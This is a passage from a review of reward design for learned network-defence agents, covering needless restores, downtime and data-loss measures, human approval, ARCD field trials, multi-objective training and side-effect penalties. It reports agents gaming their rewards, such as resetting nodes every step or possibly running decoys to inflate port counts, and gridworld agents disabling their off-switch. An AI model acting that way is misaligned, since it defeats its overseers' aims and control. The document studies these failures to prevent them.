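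Martinez and colleagues do not count restores or measure downtime. They assume that the environment's reward already reflects the harm of disrupting healthy services, but in CAGE 2 only the flat restore penalty does so. The penalty does put an upper limit on restores, since an agent that loses 17.9 points per episode cannot have averaged more than about 18. Readers cannot tell from the published scores how many of those restores were on healthy machines, or whether the advice made such restores more common.

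## What incident response practice requires a reward to encode

Incident responders try to stop an attack without stopping the work the network supports. The reward experiments in Yawning Titan and MiniCAGE scored agents only on stopping the attack. A reward that served both aims would also have to account for lost working time and lost data.

The cybersecurity framework from the US standards institute NIST treats response and recovery as separate functions. Oesch and colleagues point out that training gyms give a single agent actions for detection, response and recovery. In CAGE 2, one restore evicts the intruder and brings the host back in the same step. On a real network, responders would often contain the intruder first, then decide when to rebuild the machine and what to save from it. Oesch and colleagues suggest training separate agents for different stages. An agent with only containment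 actions could not erase the design office's drawings, though it could still cut the office off from its file server.

They add that researchers have done little to establish whether the actions in these gyms would work in practice. It is also unclear which of them an agent would be permitted to take under the policies of a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's network.

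### Advice from a workshop of 25 specialists

Hicks and colleagues based their guidance on an online workshop they ran in November 2025. The 25 participants came from universities, industry and government, and had experience applying reinforcement learning to cyber defence. They discussed the weaknesses of current gyms, then choices in modelling and testing, and finally best practice. In each session, participants answered set questions individually on a shared whiteboard, then discussed them as a group. The organisers looked for recurring themes on the whiteboard and in their notes, and invited participants to contribute to the paper.

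This is a good way to collect practical knowledge that researchers rarely publish. But the paper doesn't report how many participants held each view, and people who build gyms may see the problem differently from people who have to explain a production stoppage to a factory manager.

Hicks and colleagues describe the usual goal of network defence as keeping hosts uncompromised while the system continues to meet its users' demands. A network with no compromised hosts still fails this goal if nobody can use it. Lohn and colleagues give the extreme example of an agent that is told only to keep malware off every system and succeeds by turning them all off.

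Under the guidance, designers should specify the problem before they choose any numbers. They should state which hosts matter, what the organisation needs (such as high availability of user data), what attackers want and what defenders can do. They should also record what they are unsure about, including how often the defender will misclassify malware. They should then justify the reward in writing in terms of these requirements, a standard most published rewards would not meet. Hicks and colleagues also warn that a reward can accidentally treat very different events as equivalent, as CAGE 2 does with restoring a user's machine and restoring an operational server.

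On real networks, scans and restores can take seconds or much longer, and they overlap with one another and with the attack. A gym whose actions have no duration cannot measure how long a reset keeps people from working. Hicks and colleagues recommend giving actions realistic, variable durations. They cite R3ACE, a gym that models events in continuous time, as a good example, although its developers have demonstrated it only on a very small problem.

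### What to measure

Suppose 20 people in the design office depend on the file server, and a reset takes it offline for two hours. The last backup was at noon, it is now four o'clock, and ten people have been saving new drawings to the server all afternoon. The table applies some common aims of incident response to a reset after a false alarm.

| Aim | What to measure | Result for the needless reset |
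|---|---|---|
| Use the mildest action that works | Harm from the chosen action, minus harm from the mildest one that would have protected the network as well | 80 person-hours, since doing nothing would have been enough |
| Limit downtime | People affected × hours of interruption | 20 × 2 = 40 person-hours |
| Protect critical hosts | A weight for each host or service, which may change over time | Higher on the day before a deadline |
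| Preserve data | Work saved since the last usable copy | 10 × 4 = 40 person-hours |
| Preserve evidence | Share of resets before which the agent copied logs, disk and memory | None |
| Prefer reversible actions | Time needed to undo the action, and anything that nobody can undo | Two hours for the service; the drawings are gone |
| Get approval for severe steps | Share of severe actions that a person reviewed first, and the time spent waiting | None |

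The first measure comes closest to measuring needless disruption directly, but it depends on knowing what a milder action would have achieved. In a simulator, an evaluator can return to the moment before the reset, try each alternative many times and compare the results. On a live network, the evaluator sees only one outcome and must rely on expert judgement to estimate the others. The evaluator also has to decide whether to judge the agent by the host's true state or by the evidence the agent had, a choice that changed the results of the CAGE 4 audit.

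Counting person-hours distinguishes the file server from a workstation, where the same two-hour reset would interrupt one person for two person-hours. The count is still approximate, because some staff could work on other tasks while the server was offline, and two hours lost just before a deadline could be worse than a day lost in a quiet week.

Deciding which hosts are critical is harder on a large network, where nobody may have a complete list of what depends on what. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) describes an attempt to automate this decision. Frazer-Nash, a British consultancy, led much of Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), a Dstl-funded research programme to develop self-defending military systems. The company Riskaware developed a classifier for the programme that uses patterns in network traffic to sort machines into critical and non-critical. Riskaware later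 added models for networks on which a machine's importance changes over time, but a shortage of fully labelled data limited the classifier's usefulness on real networks. With only two categories, the reward's designer would also still have to decide how much more a critical machine matters.

An organisation may already have suitable figures for lost time and lost data, because contingency plans commonly set two limits for each service. The *recovery time objective* is the longest outage the organisation plans to accept, and the *recovery point objective* is the longest period of recent data it is prepared to lose. If the design office set these at four hours and one hour, the reset would meet the first limit with two hours to spare and exceed the second by three hours. A single restore penalty cannot represent both results. The limits would not supply every number in a reward, though, because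 they define what is unacceptable but not how bad a shorter outage is.

A typical gym assigns no value to preserving evidence. If a reset destroys the traces of a break-in, investigators may never learn how the intruder got in, and the same route stays open. After a false alarm, the evidence could help someone correct the detector. Both benefits may come long after a training episode ends, so an agent would need a separate incentive or a fixed rule to save evidence before a reset.

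Lohn and colleagues call for another kind of record, a log of the agent's decisions and its reasons for them. Reviewers could use it to check whether an action was lawful and proportionate. Such a log is harder to produce than a copy of the disk because a neural network does not normally give reasons for its decisions.

### When a response is worth its cost

A response should not do more harm than it prevents. Because the defender is usually unsure whether an alarm is genuine, it has to compare averages. If p is the chance of an intruder, the best response is the one with the lowest value of:

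expected harm = C + pL

Here C is the average harm the response itself causes, and L is the damage an intruder would still do after it. The break-even rule for restoring a host is a simple case with two options, but C and L now stand for actual harm to the organisation, which the penalties in a reward may misstate.

For the file server, p is about 0.16. Suppose that an intruder left alone would do 200 person-hours of damage, and that any defensive response would prevent all of it. Resetting the server immediately would lose 80 person-hours, and leaving it alone would lose 32 on average. The agent could instead isolate the server for 15 minutes while an analyst checks the alarm and copies the new drawings, then reset it only if the alarm is genuine. The isolation would lose 5 person-hours and the possible reset would add 6.4 on average, for a total of 11.4.

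Isolating the server and then checking it is therefore the best of the three options. If an intruder would do only 50 person-hours of damage, leaving the server alone would be best, with an expected loss of 8 person-hours. The two options have equal expected losses when the possible damage is about 71 person-hours.

Isolation does well here because the analyst can reverse it after a false alarm. This advantage shrinks as the alarm becomes more reliable. If the server held no unsaved work, an immediate reset would take 40 person-hours, and isolating it first would be better only if the chance of an intruder was below 87.5%. A reward that always favoured isolating first would make the agent waste time when the evidence was conclusive.

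The comparison also requires a common unit for very different harms. Stolen customer records have no obvious equivalent in hours of interrupted work, and organisations would disagree about how to convert one into the other. Oesch and colleagues expect a payment-card business to put confidentiality first, while another organisation might tolerate an intruder as long as its service kept running. A research company might prefer to lead intruders into a decoy network and study them.

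Oesch and colleagues suggest that defenders could adjust the weights for these goals without retraining the agent. This would not work for an ordinary agent, because the reward affects its behaviour only during training. If the design office doubled the weight on availability afterwards, the agent's score would change but its policy would stay the same. An agent could respond to the new weight only if it had been trained with the weights as an input, over many different settings.

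### When a person should decide

Lohn and colleagues interviewed 23 experts from government, industry, academia and international law about the obstacles to autonomous defence. An agent that waits for approval at every step loses its speed advantage, but some actions are risky, such as temporarily stopping a service or permanently wiping a user's computer. Even human defenders rarely have complete freedom to act. Lohn and colleagues therefore suggest levels of autonomy that depend on how complex an action is and how much harm a mistake would do. They also ask whether an agent should have more freedom in an emergency, and whether some actions should always need a person's approval.

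The value of asking depends on how quickly an intruder does damage. Suppose that a needless reset does R person-hours of harm, an intruder does h person-hours of damage per hour, and a reviewer takes w hours to answer. If the reviewer always makes the right decision, asking is worthwhile when:

p × h × w < (1 − p) × R

For the file server in the afternoon, R is 80. If an analyst replies within 15 minutes, asking is worthwhile unless an intruder would do more than 1,680 person-hours of damage per hour. At night, a reset would interrupt nobody and destroy only the drawings, so R would be 40. But the reply might take 12 hours, and asking would then be worthwhile only if an intruder did less than 17.5 person-hours of damage per hour. An approval rule that is sensible during office hours could be bad overnight unless someone is on call.

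Some attacks leave no time for a review. Lohn and colleagues describe HermeticWiper, malware that made computers in Ukraine unusable on the eve of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Engineers analysed it within hours, but the attackers were already inside the victims' networks. Other attacks are slow enough for people to keep up with, since large files take time to copy out of a network and an attacker may move slowly to avoid detection. An agent could also isolate a machine straight away and ask for approval only before wiping it.

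Approval protects users only if the reviewer has time to assess each request. The CAGE 4 defender KEEP restored hosts about 77 times per episode. An analyst asked to approve that many restores might soon do so without checking them, which would delay the defence without preventing needless restores. It would be useful to measure both how often the agent asks and how often reviewers catch a mistaken request.

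### How much of this belongs in the reward

A reward with a term for every row of the table would need at least seven weights, and someone would have to justify each one. Hicks and colleagues instead recommend sparse rewards, because detailed ones can introduce biases and impose arbitrary trade-offs. This recommendation is difficult to combine with their advice that a reward should reflect operational requirements.

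Their case for sparse rewards relies on the experiments of Bates and colleagues, whose score left out downtime. (Hicks and Bates worked on both papers.) But a sparse reward could account for users, for example by giving the agent a point for each step in which no host is compromised and every required service is available. The Yawning Titan agents that reset a node at every step would have earned nothing under this rule if their resets had interrupted a required service, so they would have needed another strategy.

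This all-or-nothing rule has problems too. A step with one workstation offline would earn as little as a step with the whole network offline, so once an outage had begun, the agent would lose nothing by adding another that ended at the same time. During a long attack that made some downtime unavoidable, it would have no reason to limit the amount. The rule would handle lost data even worse. Drawings the agent has erased cannot be recovered, so if the reward also required that no data had been lost, one bad reset would remove every remaining point in the episode and leave the agent with no incentive to defend anything.

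A designer could reduce these effects by including only a few critical services in the sparse reward and handling other harms through separate penalties or hard limits. Some things may only need to be measured in testing. Hicks and colleagues recommend judging agents by what happened on the network, such as which hosts came under attack and where the agent acted most, because an average reward measures only how well the agent maximised that reward. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

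An agent cannot learn to game a measure that plays no part in its training. Developers who test 50 agents and keep the one with the least downtime are still optimising for low downtime, although much less intensively than a training algorithm would. However, training gives an agent no incentive to do well on a measure left out of its reward. Testing can reveal needless resets, but the developers then have to change the reward, the available actions or the training to prevent them.

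Hicks and colleagues consider problem formulation the main obstacle to progress, ahead of the choice of learning algorithm. But some of the rewards that Bates and colleagues compared favoured the same policy yet produced very different agents. Even a reward that described incident response perfectly would therefore be of little use if agents could not learn from it.

ARCD funded some work on broader measures. According to Frazer-Nash, BT consulted its defensive cyber teams and developed a network health score to help researchers understand an agent's real-world effects. In another project, an agent protected the network in a simulated air defence operation while a radar operator deployed air defences. A one-month extension compared optimising a cyber score with optimising a "real-world" score. The same comparison is useful for any gym, because a large gap between the results would show that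 the cyber score omitted something important.

### Tests on more realistic systems

ARCD also moved agents out of the simulators where they had learned. In one three-month project, Applied Data Science Partners (ADSP) transferred agents from PrimAITE to Imaginary Yak, an emulated network. A larger project then transferred agents from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, the programme's most realistic general test environment. According to QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps*, ADSP, BMT and Frazer-Nash developed the agents, and QinetiQ evaluated them independently.

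Hicks and colleagues call PalisAIDE a real system that runs on virtual machines and hardware, while Frazer-Nash describes it as a fully virtualised test range on Microsoft's Azure cloud. By either description, it was a test environment that no organisation depended on as its network. Hicks and colleagues cite Short as reporting that the transfer had some success but required significant engineering work.

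QinetiQ's method is more relevant to needless disruption than the usual averaging of rewards. Both environments represented a military communications network with two types of attacker and a range of users. QinetiQ scored the agents by how well the users could achieve four mission objectives. It first measured mission success without an attack or a defender, then measured the damage from attacks, how well the agent could recover the network, and any harm the agent did when there was no attack.

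Two differences summarise this comparison:

benefit = success under attack with the agent − success under attack without it

harm = success in peacetime without the agent − success in peacetime with it

Suppose an agent raises mission success from 60% to 85% during attacks but lowers it from 98% to 95% at other times. Because the gain is 25 percentage points and the loss is 3, the agent improves mission success overall only if the network is under attack more than about 11% of the time. On a network under attack 1% of the time, it would do more harm than good by this measure. The measure would need another term for harms that outlast an attack, such as stolen secrets.

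The Sleep attacker in CAGE 2 is a limited version of the peacetime test, but only the fixed restore penalty can lower the score there. QinetiQ's version can detect any interference with a mission, including blocked traffic. QinetiQ reports that the evaluation revealed differences in how the two environments were configured, and that more varied training could make the agents more robust. Its account gives no mission scores, so readers cannot tell how much harm the agents did in peacetime.

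Other ARCD teams used physical equipment. BMT and ADSP deployed defending agents on Dstl's stand-in for a Royal Navy platform management system, which controls a ship's machinery. Dstl built a software layer between the agents and the equipment to reduce the mismatch with the simulator. *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025), by Frazer-Nash, the company that led the research, calls this the first demonstration of autonomous cyber defence in a representative military control system.

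Exalens, another contractor, developed an agent that gives "first aid" to machines in the field. It either takes containment actions itself or recommends them to an operator with no specialist training, which gains time for a proper repair. Exalens first demonstrated the agent against a real attack on a small robot, then worked with Frazer-Nash to install it on a Dstl drone. Frazer-Nash reports that the agent was successfully integrated in initial field trials. The project also planned to adjust the agent's choice of actions according to "rules of engagement", which are a limit outside the reward. The emphasis on containment before recovery is closer to incident response practice than the single restore action in CAGE 2.

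These two trials are evidence that learned defenders can run on real equipment. Frazer-Nash's descriptions of them give no figures for downtime or lost data, so the trials are not yet evidence that the defenders avoid needless disruption. Success against a scripted attack can also be misleading. In another ARCD project, BAE Systems trained new attackers specifically to beat the winning CAGE 2 defender and found that defender highly exploitable.

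The CASTLE programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, requires developers to show that their agents work in part of an existing network. Oesch and colleagues caution that an agent that passed this test could still be hard to retrain for another organisation, whose network layout, monitoring data and goals might all differ.

### Whether anyone has deployed a learned defender

The two reports that found no learned defender in operational use date from 2023 and 2024. When ARCD ended in March 2025, Frazer-Nash said the research had provided evidence that autonomous responses were feasible on real networks and had identified the main challenges for operational use. QinetiQ listed work still needed before deployment, including standards for accepting an agent into service, better cooperation between agents and human operators, and tools for installing agents on military systems.

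In July 2025, Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025) announced a two-year project to further develop research on cyber situational awareness, meaning an up-to-date understanding of what is happening on a network. The project is meant to support human users, or teams of people and AI in the future. GovConExec, a trade publication, reports that many ARCD projects had reached early trials and that the new contract is meant to turn the research into operational capabilities.

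None of these sources describes a learned defender in routine operational use, and Hicks and colleagues were still writing in 2026 about how to prepare agents for real networks. Companies and armed forces may have systems they do not discuss publicly. Many organisations use automated response software, but Frazer-Nash notes that such tools have traditionally followed rule-based playbooks. If a rule-based tool isolates a healthy server, the cause may be a bad rule or a false alarm, but it is not reward hacking, because the tool did not learn from a reward.

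The sources also report no deployed defender gaming its reward, but this is only weak reassurance because they describe no deployed learned defender that could have done so.

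## Penalties for side effects and separate objectives for availability

To discourage needless disruption, a designer can subtract a penalty for lost service from the reward or score availability separately. Researchers have tried both on simulated networks. They have also developed general penalties for side effects, which could cover harms that nobody thought to list, but these penalties are hard to apply when an attacker is present.

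### A downtime charge for every defence

*Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations* (Nyberg and Johnson, 2023) models a network as an attack graph, a map of the steps an attacker can take and the steps that each one makes possible. Some of the steps are flags, which the attacker tries to capture. The defender can switch on defences, such as encrypting a file or changing a firewall rule. Each defence blocks particular attack steps and reverses any earlier compromise of them, but the defender cannot switch it off.

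The defender's reward at each step is:

r = −c_d × (defences switched on) − c_f × (flags captured in this step)

The downtime cost, c_d, is 1 point per step for every active defence. Nyberg and Johnson included it to stop the defender from shutting off the whole system. They set the penalty for losing a flag, c_f, at 1.5 times the total time the attacker would need to complete every attack step, so that it would exceed the total downtime cost of running one defence from the start.

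Unlike Yawning Titan's one-off penalty for isolation, this penalty grows for as long as the disruption lasts. A defender that waits for better evidence avoids losing a point per step but risks losing a flag. The penalty stops when the attacker has no steps left to attack, because the episode ends, but on a real network the service would stay off until someone restored it.

The defender sees the attack only through a detector that misses some compromised steps and falsely reports others. Nyberg and Johnson used PPO to train a separate agent for each of 15 combinations of the detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate. They compared these agents with a defender that acted at random and with a "tripwire" rule, which switches on a defence whenever the detector reports an attack on something that defence protects.

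Across all combinations, the learned agents averaged −50, the tripwire −73 and the random defender −72. The learned agents did better than the tripwire in all but two combinations. In those two, false alerts were very common, the detector missed no attacks, and the difference was not statistically significant. The tripwire did especially badly when the detector missed attacks. Because each agent was trained and tested with the same error rates, the results do not show how it would perform if the detector became less reliable after training.

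The learned agents also lost their advantage on larger networks. With both error rates at 10%, they scored worse than the tripwire on graphs of 40, 60 and 80 steps. Nyberg and Johnson used the same training settings for every size, and suspect that larger graphs needed different ones. They also point out that the learned policies choose partly at random. Over a long episode, such an agent will sometimes pick an unlikely action, and since it cannot undo a defence, it could eventually switch on all of them even if the attacker did nothing. This would cause needless disruption even if the reward penalised downtime correctly.

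Nyberg and Johnson's experiment shows that an agent can learn to balance downtime against intrusion on a small graph. They report total rewards and the share of flags captured, but not how many defences blocked steps the attacker was not attempting, so the results do not show how much of the remaining downtime was needless.

### A separate score for what users can reach

A single reward fixes the relative weight of security and downtime before training. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024) kept the two objectives separate so that they could train agents with different priorities and compare the results. The work was part of the ARCD programme.

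They started from CAGE 2, but the defender could master one of their objectives every time. To make the task harder, they increased the user machines from five to nine and the enterprise servers from three to six, and lengthened the episodes to 512 steps. The attacker was Meander.

Their first experiment split the CAGE 2 reward into two parts, one for the attacker's access to machines and one for restores and disruptions of the operational server. They trained agents with multi-objective PPO (MOPPO), a version of PPO that estimates the future return for each objective separately and combines the estimates using fixed weights. With equal weights, MOPPO learned about 30% faster than ordinary PPO and ended with a reward about 17% higher. Equal weights rank policies exactly as the undivided reward does, so the improvement came from easier learning, not a better definition of the task.

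The main experiment added user access, an objective that CAGE 2 lacks. At each step, a simulated user tries to connect to a randomly selected machine, and the agent earns a point for every port the user can reach. (A port is a numbered connection point through which a program offers a service.) The other objective, security, was the whole CAGE 2 reward. O'Driscoll and colleagues varied the weight on user access from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, gave the remaining weight to security, and tested each resulting policy in 1,000 episodes.

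Agents trained with a weight of up to 0.2 on user access behaved much like those trained on security alone. Between about 0.3 and 0.6, user access rose substantially with what O'Driscoll and colleagues call "minimal impact" on security. Above 0.6, security fell steeply and user access improved little. At a weight of 1, the attacker repeatedly disrupted the operational server.

An appendix lists average returns for 11 policies without stating their weights. If the list runs in order of weight, as the pattern suggests, the results include these:

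| Weight on user access | Security score | Ports reached per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −687 | 2,360 |
| 0.3 | −741 | 3,535 |
| 0.5 | −873 | 3,662 |
| 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0.7 | −1,754 | 5,181 |
| 1 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

At a weight of 0.3, users reached 50% more ports than at 0 and the security loss was only 8% greater, which fits the description of minimal impact. At 0.6, users reached twice as many ports as at 0, but the security loss was 69% greater. An organisation might accept that trade-off, but the added loss is not minimal. Raising the weight from 0.6 to 1 let users reach only 14% more ports and made the security loss almost four times as large.

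The security score also includes the 1-point penalty for each restore, so readers cannot tell how much of the 1,159-point loss came from intruders and how much from the defender's own restores.

The number of open ports may also be a poor measure of users' access. O'Driscoll and colleagues explain that the defender can start additional services, which open more ports, and that a restore stops those services. In standard CAGE 2, the only services the defender can start are decoys. Unless the modified version added others, the agent could score well on access by running many decoys, whose ports no employee needs. This would be a new form of reward hacking. A restore would then lose points mainly because it removed the decoys, since normal services return at once. Counting only the services that staff require would remove the incentive to run extra decoys.

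### How weights select a policy

The 11 policies approximate a *Pareto front*, the set of policies for which improving one objective means worsening another. A security team could compare what each policy achieves and then choose a compromise, which is easier than guessing in advance how many points to deduct for an hour of downtime.

Finding the front by training with a weighted sum has several limits. The weights depend on the units, so a weight of 0.6 would mean something different if the agent earned a point per service instead of per port. Evenly spaced weights can also produce clusters of nearly identical policies with wide gaps between them. Each additional objective multiplies the number of weight combinations to train. Each policy took about four hours to train, so 11 policies took about 44 hours.

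A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose one policy scores 10 for security and 0 for access, a second scores 0 for security and 10 for access, and a third scores 4 for both. Neither of the first two beats the third on both objectives, so the third lies on the Pareto front. But whatever the weights, one of the first two has a weighted average of at least 5 and the third has only 4, so training never selects the third. An agent that picked between the first two at random, with equal probability, would average 5 on both objectives, but it would leave the network undefended in half of attacks, which few organisations would want.

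Chebyshev scaling avoids this by minimising the largest weighted shortfall from the best possible score on each objective. With equal weights, the middle policy falls short by 6 on both objectives and each extreme policy falls short by 10 on one, so the method selects the middle policy. O'Driscoll and colleagues tried this method and found some marginally better policies, but more of the policies clustered at the extremes.

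Their results also show signs of poor learning. Under any choice of weights, either the −741 policy or the −1,159 policy in the table would score better than the policy with a security score of −873 and 3,662 ports, so a perfect learner would never have produced it. The same applies to four more of the 11 policies in the appendix. The true front is probably better than the published one, and the weight at which security begins to collapse might change with more training or a different random seed.

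The second algorithm, a Pareto-conditioned network (PCN), trains a single neural network for the whole front. The user gives the trained agent a target return for each objective and the number of steps available to reach those targets. In principle, a security team could then change priorities during an incident without retraining the agent.

The PCN performed poorly. O'Driscoll and colleagues trained it for 48 hours and then gave it the average returns of the 11 MOPPO policies as targets. Its results were roughly the same whatever the target and varied widely between episodes. It usually exceeded the target for user access and fell short of the target for security. The researchers attribute this to randomness in the attacker and the users, because a PCN cannot distinguish high returns due to its actions from those due to chance.

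Switching between separately trained policies worked better. In two demonstration episodes, O'Driscoll and colleagues replaced a security-only policy with an access-only policy halfway through, or the reverse, and the balance between security and access changed accordingly. They suggest that a higher-level controller could choose among policies based on users' current needs and intelligence about likely attacks. The design office could then switch to a policy that favours access the day before a deadline, as long as someone had already trained one.

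### Penalising side effects in general

Downtime costs and port counts cover only the harms the designer has listed. Neither experiment included lost data. Side-effect penalties aim to discourage unnecessary changes without needing a complete list of harms. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) opens with the example of an agent that should eliminate a computer virus without needlessly deleting files.

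Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form of such a penalty:

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

R_spec is the reward the designer specified. The *baseline*, bₜ, is the state used for comparison, such as the state the network would be in if the agent had done nothing. The *deviation measure*, d, quantifies how far the actual state is from the baseline, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

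Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by what the agent can no longer bring about. They define the reachability of state y from state x as:

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γ_r^N]

Here N is the number of steps that the agent needs to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor. If the agent can never reach y, the reachability is 0. *Relative reachability* then averages the losses over the set S of all states:

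d_RR(sₜ; bₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(bₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

With γ_r at 0.99, isolating the file server puts a state in which the server is online one step further away, reducing that state's reachability from 1 to 0.99. Erasing the only copy of the afternoon's drawings reduces the reachability of every state that contains them to 0. The measure therefore distinguishes temporary interruption from permanent loss without a separate penalty for either. It also distinguishes large losses from small ones. By contrast, a simpler measure based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, whether it destroys one drawing or a thousand.

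Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a set of additional tasks, each with its own reward function. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could do those tasks:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on task i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Dividing by the second sum makes the penalty independent of the scale of the additional rewards.

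In the design office example, two additional tasks are keeping the older drawings available to staff and keeping the afternoon's drawings available. Over the next ten steps, each task earns a point for every step in which staff can open the files. There is no intruder, a reset takes the server offline for two steps, and the agent can reconnect an isolated server one step later.

| Action | Older drawings | Afternoon's drawings | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
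|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Isolate the server | 9 | 9 | 2/20 = 0.1 |
| Reset the server | 8 | 0 | 12/20 = 0.6 |
| Reset it after copying the drawings | 8 | 8 | 4/20 = 0.2 |

If λ is 5, the agent loses 3 points for an immediate reset and 1 point for a reset after copying the files. The CAGE 2 reward subtracts 1 point in either case. Under the break-even rule, the agent would therefore need stronger evidence of an intruder before resetting, and it would have a reason to save the drawings first.

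The example works because both tasks concern staff access. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that these measures depend on what the agent itself could achieve. If the tasks concerned only the agent's own access, cutting staff off from a server might carry no penalty, because an agent with a management connection could still open files on the isolated server.

The formula also does little to encourage reconnection. Once the server is offline, doing nothing leaves it offline for another step and carries no penalty. Reconnecting it raises both values from 9 to 10, and because the formula penalises gains as well as losses, the agent loses λ × 2/18 for ending the outage. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will break a vase unless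 the agent closes the door. The agent receives a penalty for that damage when it opens the door, but once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

### When doing nothing lets the attacker win

None of these papers tests a side-effect measure on a network under attack, and neither do the experiments by Nyberg and Johnson or O'Driscoll and colleagues. How the measures would behave there has to be inferred from their formulas and from tests in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares.

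The main difficulty is that the result of doing nothing includes whatever the attacker does next. Suppose an intruder on the file server will encrypt everything on it two steps from now. To capture delayed effects like this, Turner and colleagues compare a forecast in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing throughout. The next table applies this comparison to the two staff tasks and again lists the penalties before they are multiplied by λ.

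| Action | Older drawings | Afternoon's drawings | Penalty for any change | Penalty for losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolate the server and leave it offline | 0 | 0 | 4/4 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Reset the server | 8 | 0 | 8/4 = 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Remove the intruder | 10 | 10 | 16/4 = 4 | 0 |

Removing the intruder is by far the best response for the staff, but it carries the largest penalty for change because the result differs most from the ruined network the attacker would have left. Resetting the server and losing the drawings carries half that penalty. The attack also reduces the denominator from 20 to 4, which makes both penalties larger. A large enough λ would make the agent let the attack proceed.

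A shorter forecast can avoid the problem. If the comparison assumes that the agent does nothing for only one step and then does its best for each task, the agent could still remove the intruder before the encryption begins. Both values would be 10 whether the agent acted now or one step later, so removal would carry no penalty. But the shorter forecast fails against an attacker who would strike in the next step, and it can miss harm that takes longer to appear.

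Penalising only losses also solves the problem in this example. Krakovna and colleagues took this approach in 2018, and their 2020 method has a similar effect. It rewards the agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks, but only up to what it could have done after following the baseline. In an environment without randomness, the reward for a future task depends on:

min(V(sₜ), V(bₜ))

where V is the best value the agent could obtain on that task from each state. An agent that saves the file server has a higher V than the baseline, so it receives the full amount and loses nothing.

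Turner and colleagues, however, penalised gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps its ability to do almost every task, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage it from disabling its off-switch. In their gridworld tests, the version that penalised only losses did disable the switch, while the full version with forecasts did not. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference in 2018 with another baseline, but noted that penalising gains can stop an agent from making desirable changes. A network defender's main job is to make such changes, so penalising only losses seems better, with a separate safeguard to ensure that operators can switch the agent off.

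Even then, the penalty can miss harm done by the defender if the attack would have caused the same harm. If the intruder were about to encrypt the drawings, the baseline would contain no usable drawings, and a reset that erased them would count as no loss. Removing the intruder would have saved them, but the penalty would be zero for both actions. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. An agent driving the car is not penalised for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have ruined them anyway. A penalty of this kind therefore restrains the defender less when the expected attack is more destructive.

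Relative reachability has a further problem when it counts every state equally. Removing malware makes states that contain the malware unreachable, unless the intruder returns, just as deleting drawings makes states that contain the drawings unreachable. The agent could therefore lose points for removing the malware. Krakovna and colleagues propose giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. Lindner and colleagues argue more generally that a measure needs some notion of which changes are good or bad. Their example is a chemical plant whose agent minimises the total mass of its waste, even if that means producing a smaller amount of something toxic. For a network, someone has to say that drawings matter and malware does not, which is part of the work that a general penalty was supposed to avoid.

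### Choosing a different baseline

The simplest alternative is to compare the network with its starting state. The attacker's damage would then count as a deviation, so the agent would gain by repairing it. But new drawings, software updates and new user accounts would count as deviations too. A restore undoes such changes, so this penalty could encourage the agent to restore machines even without an attack.

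Krakovna and colleagues call this problem *interference*. In one of their 2018 tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the sushi off the belt when the penalty used the starting state as its baseline, because the customer eating it would be irreversible.

A baseline of inaction prevents this by treating whatever other people do as normal. But the formulas treat a customer who eats sushi and an intruder who encrypts files alike, because both are other agents making irreversible changes. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) reply that bad outcomes of the default course are not side effects, because the agent did not cause them. On this view, the ordinary reward should provide all the incentive to stop the attacker, and the penalty should only limit the damage the agent does in the process. This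 division suits network defence, provided that the agent is not penalised for defending successfully and the attacker's damage does not hide the agent's.

The point at which the inaction begins also matters. If the baseline is a network on which the agent has never acted, an agent that saves a server differs from that baseline at every later step, and a measure that penalises gains would penalise it each time. In the gridworld version, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then put it back so that it broke, as it would have if the agent had never acted. A defender that earned a one-off bonus for evicting an intruder could similarly gain by letting the intruder back in.

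Turner and colleagues' method avoids this *offsetting* by comparing each action with doing nothing from the current state. However, this also removes the incentive to reverse temporary measures, such as an isolation that is no longer needed. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) prefer to compare with doing nothing from the start of the episode, and to use the ordinary reward to discourage harmful reversals. Rewards in network defence often do this already, because they penalise the agent at every step that an intruder is present.

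Lindner and colleagues object that rewarding an agent for every step after it completes a task could encourage it to ignore side effects or resist being switched off. They conclude that researchers still need a baseline that allows useful reversals and prevents harmful ones.

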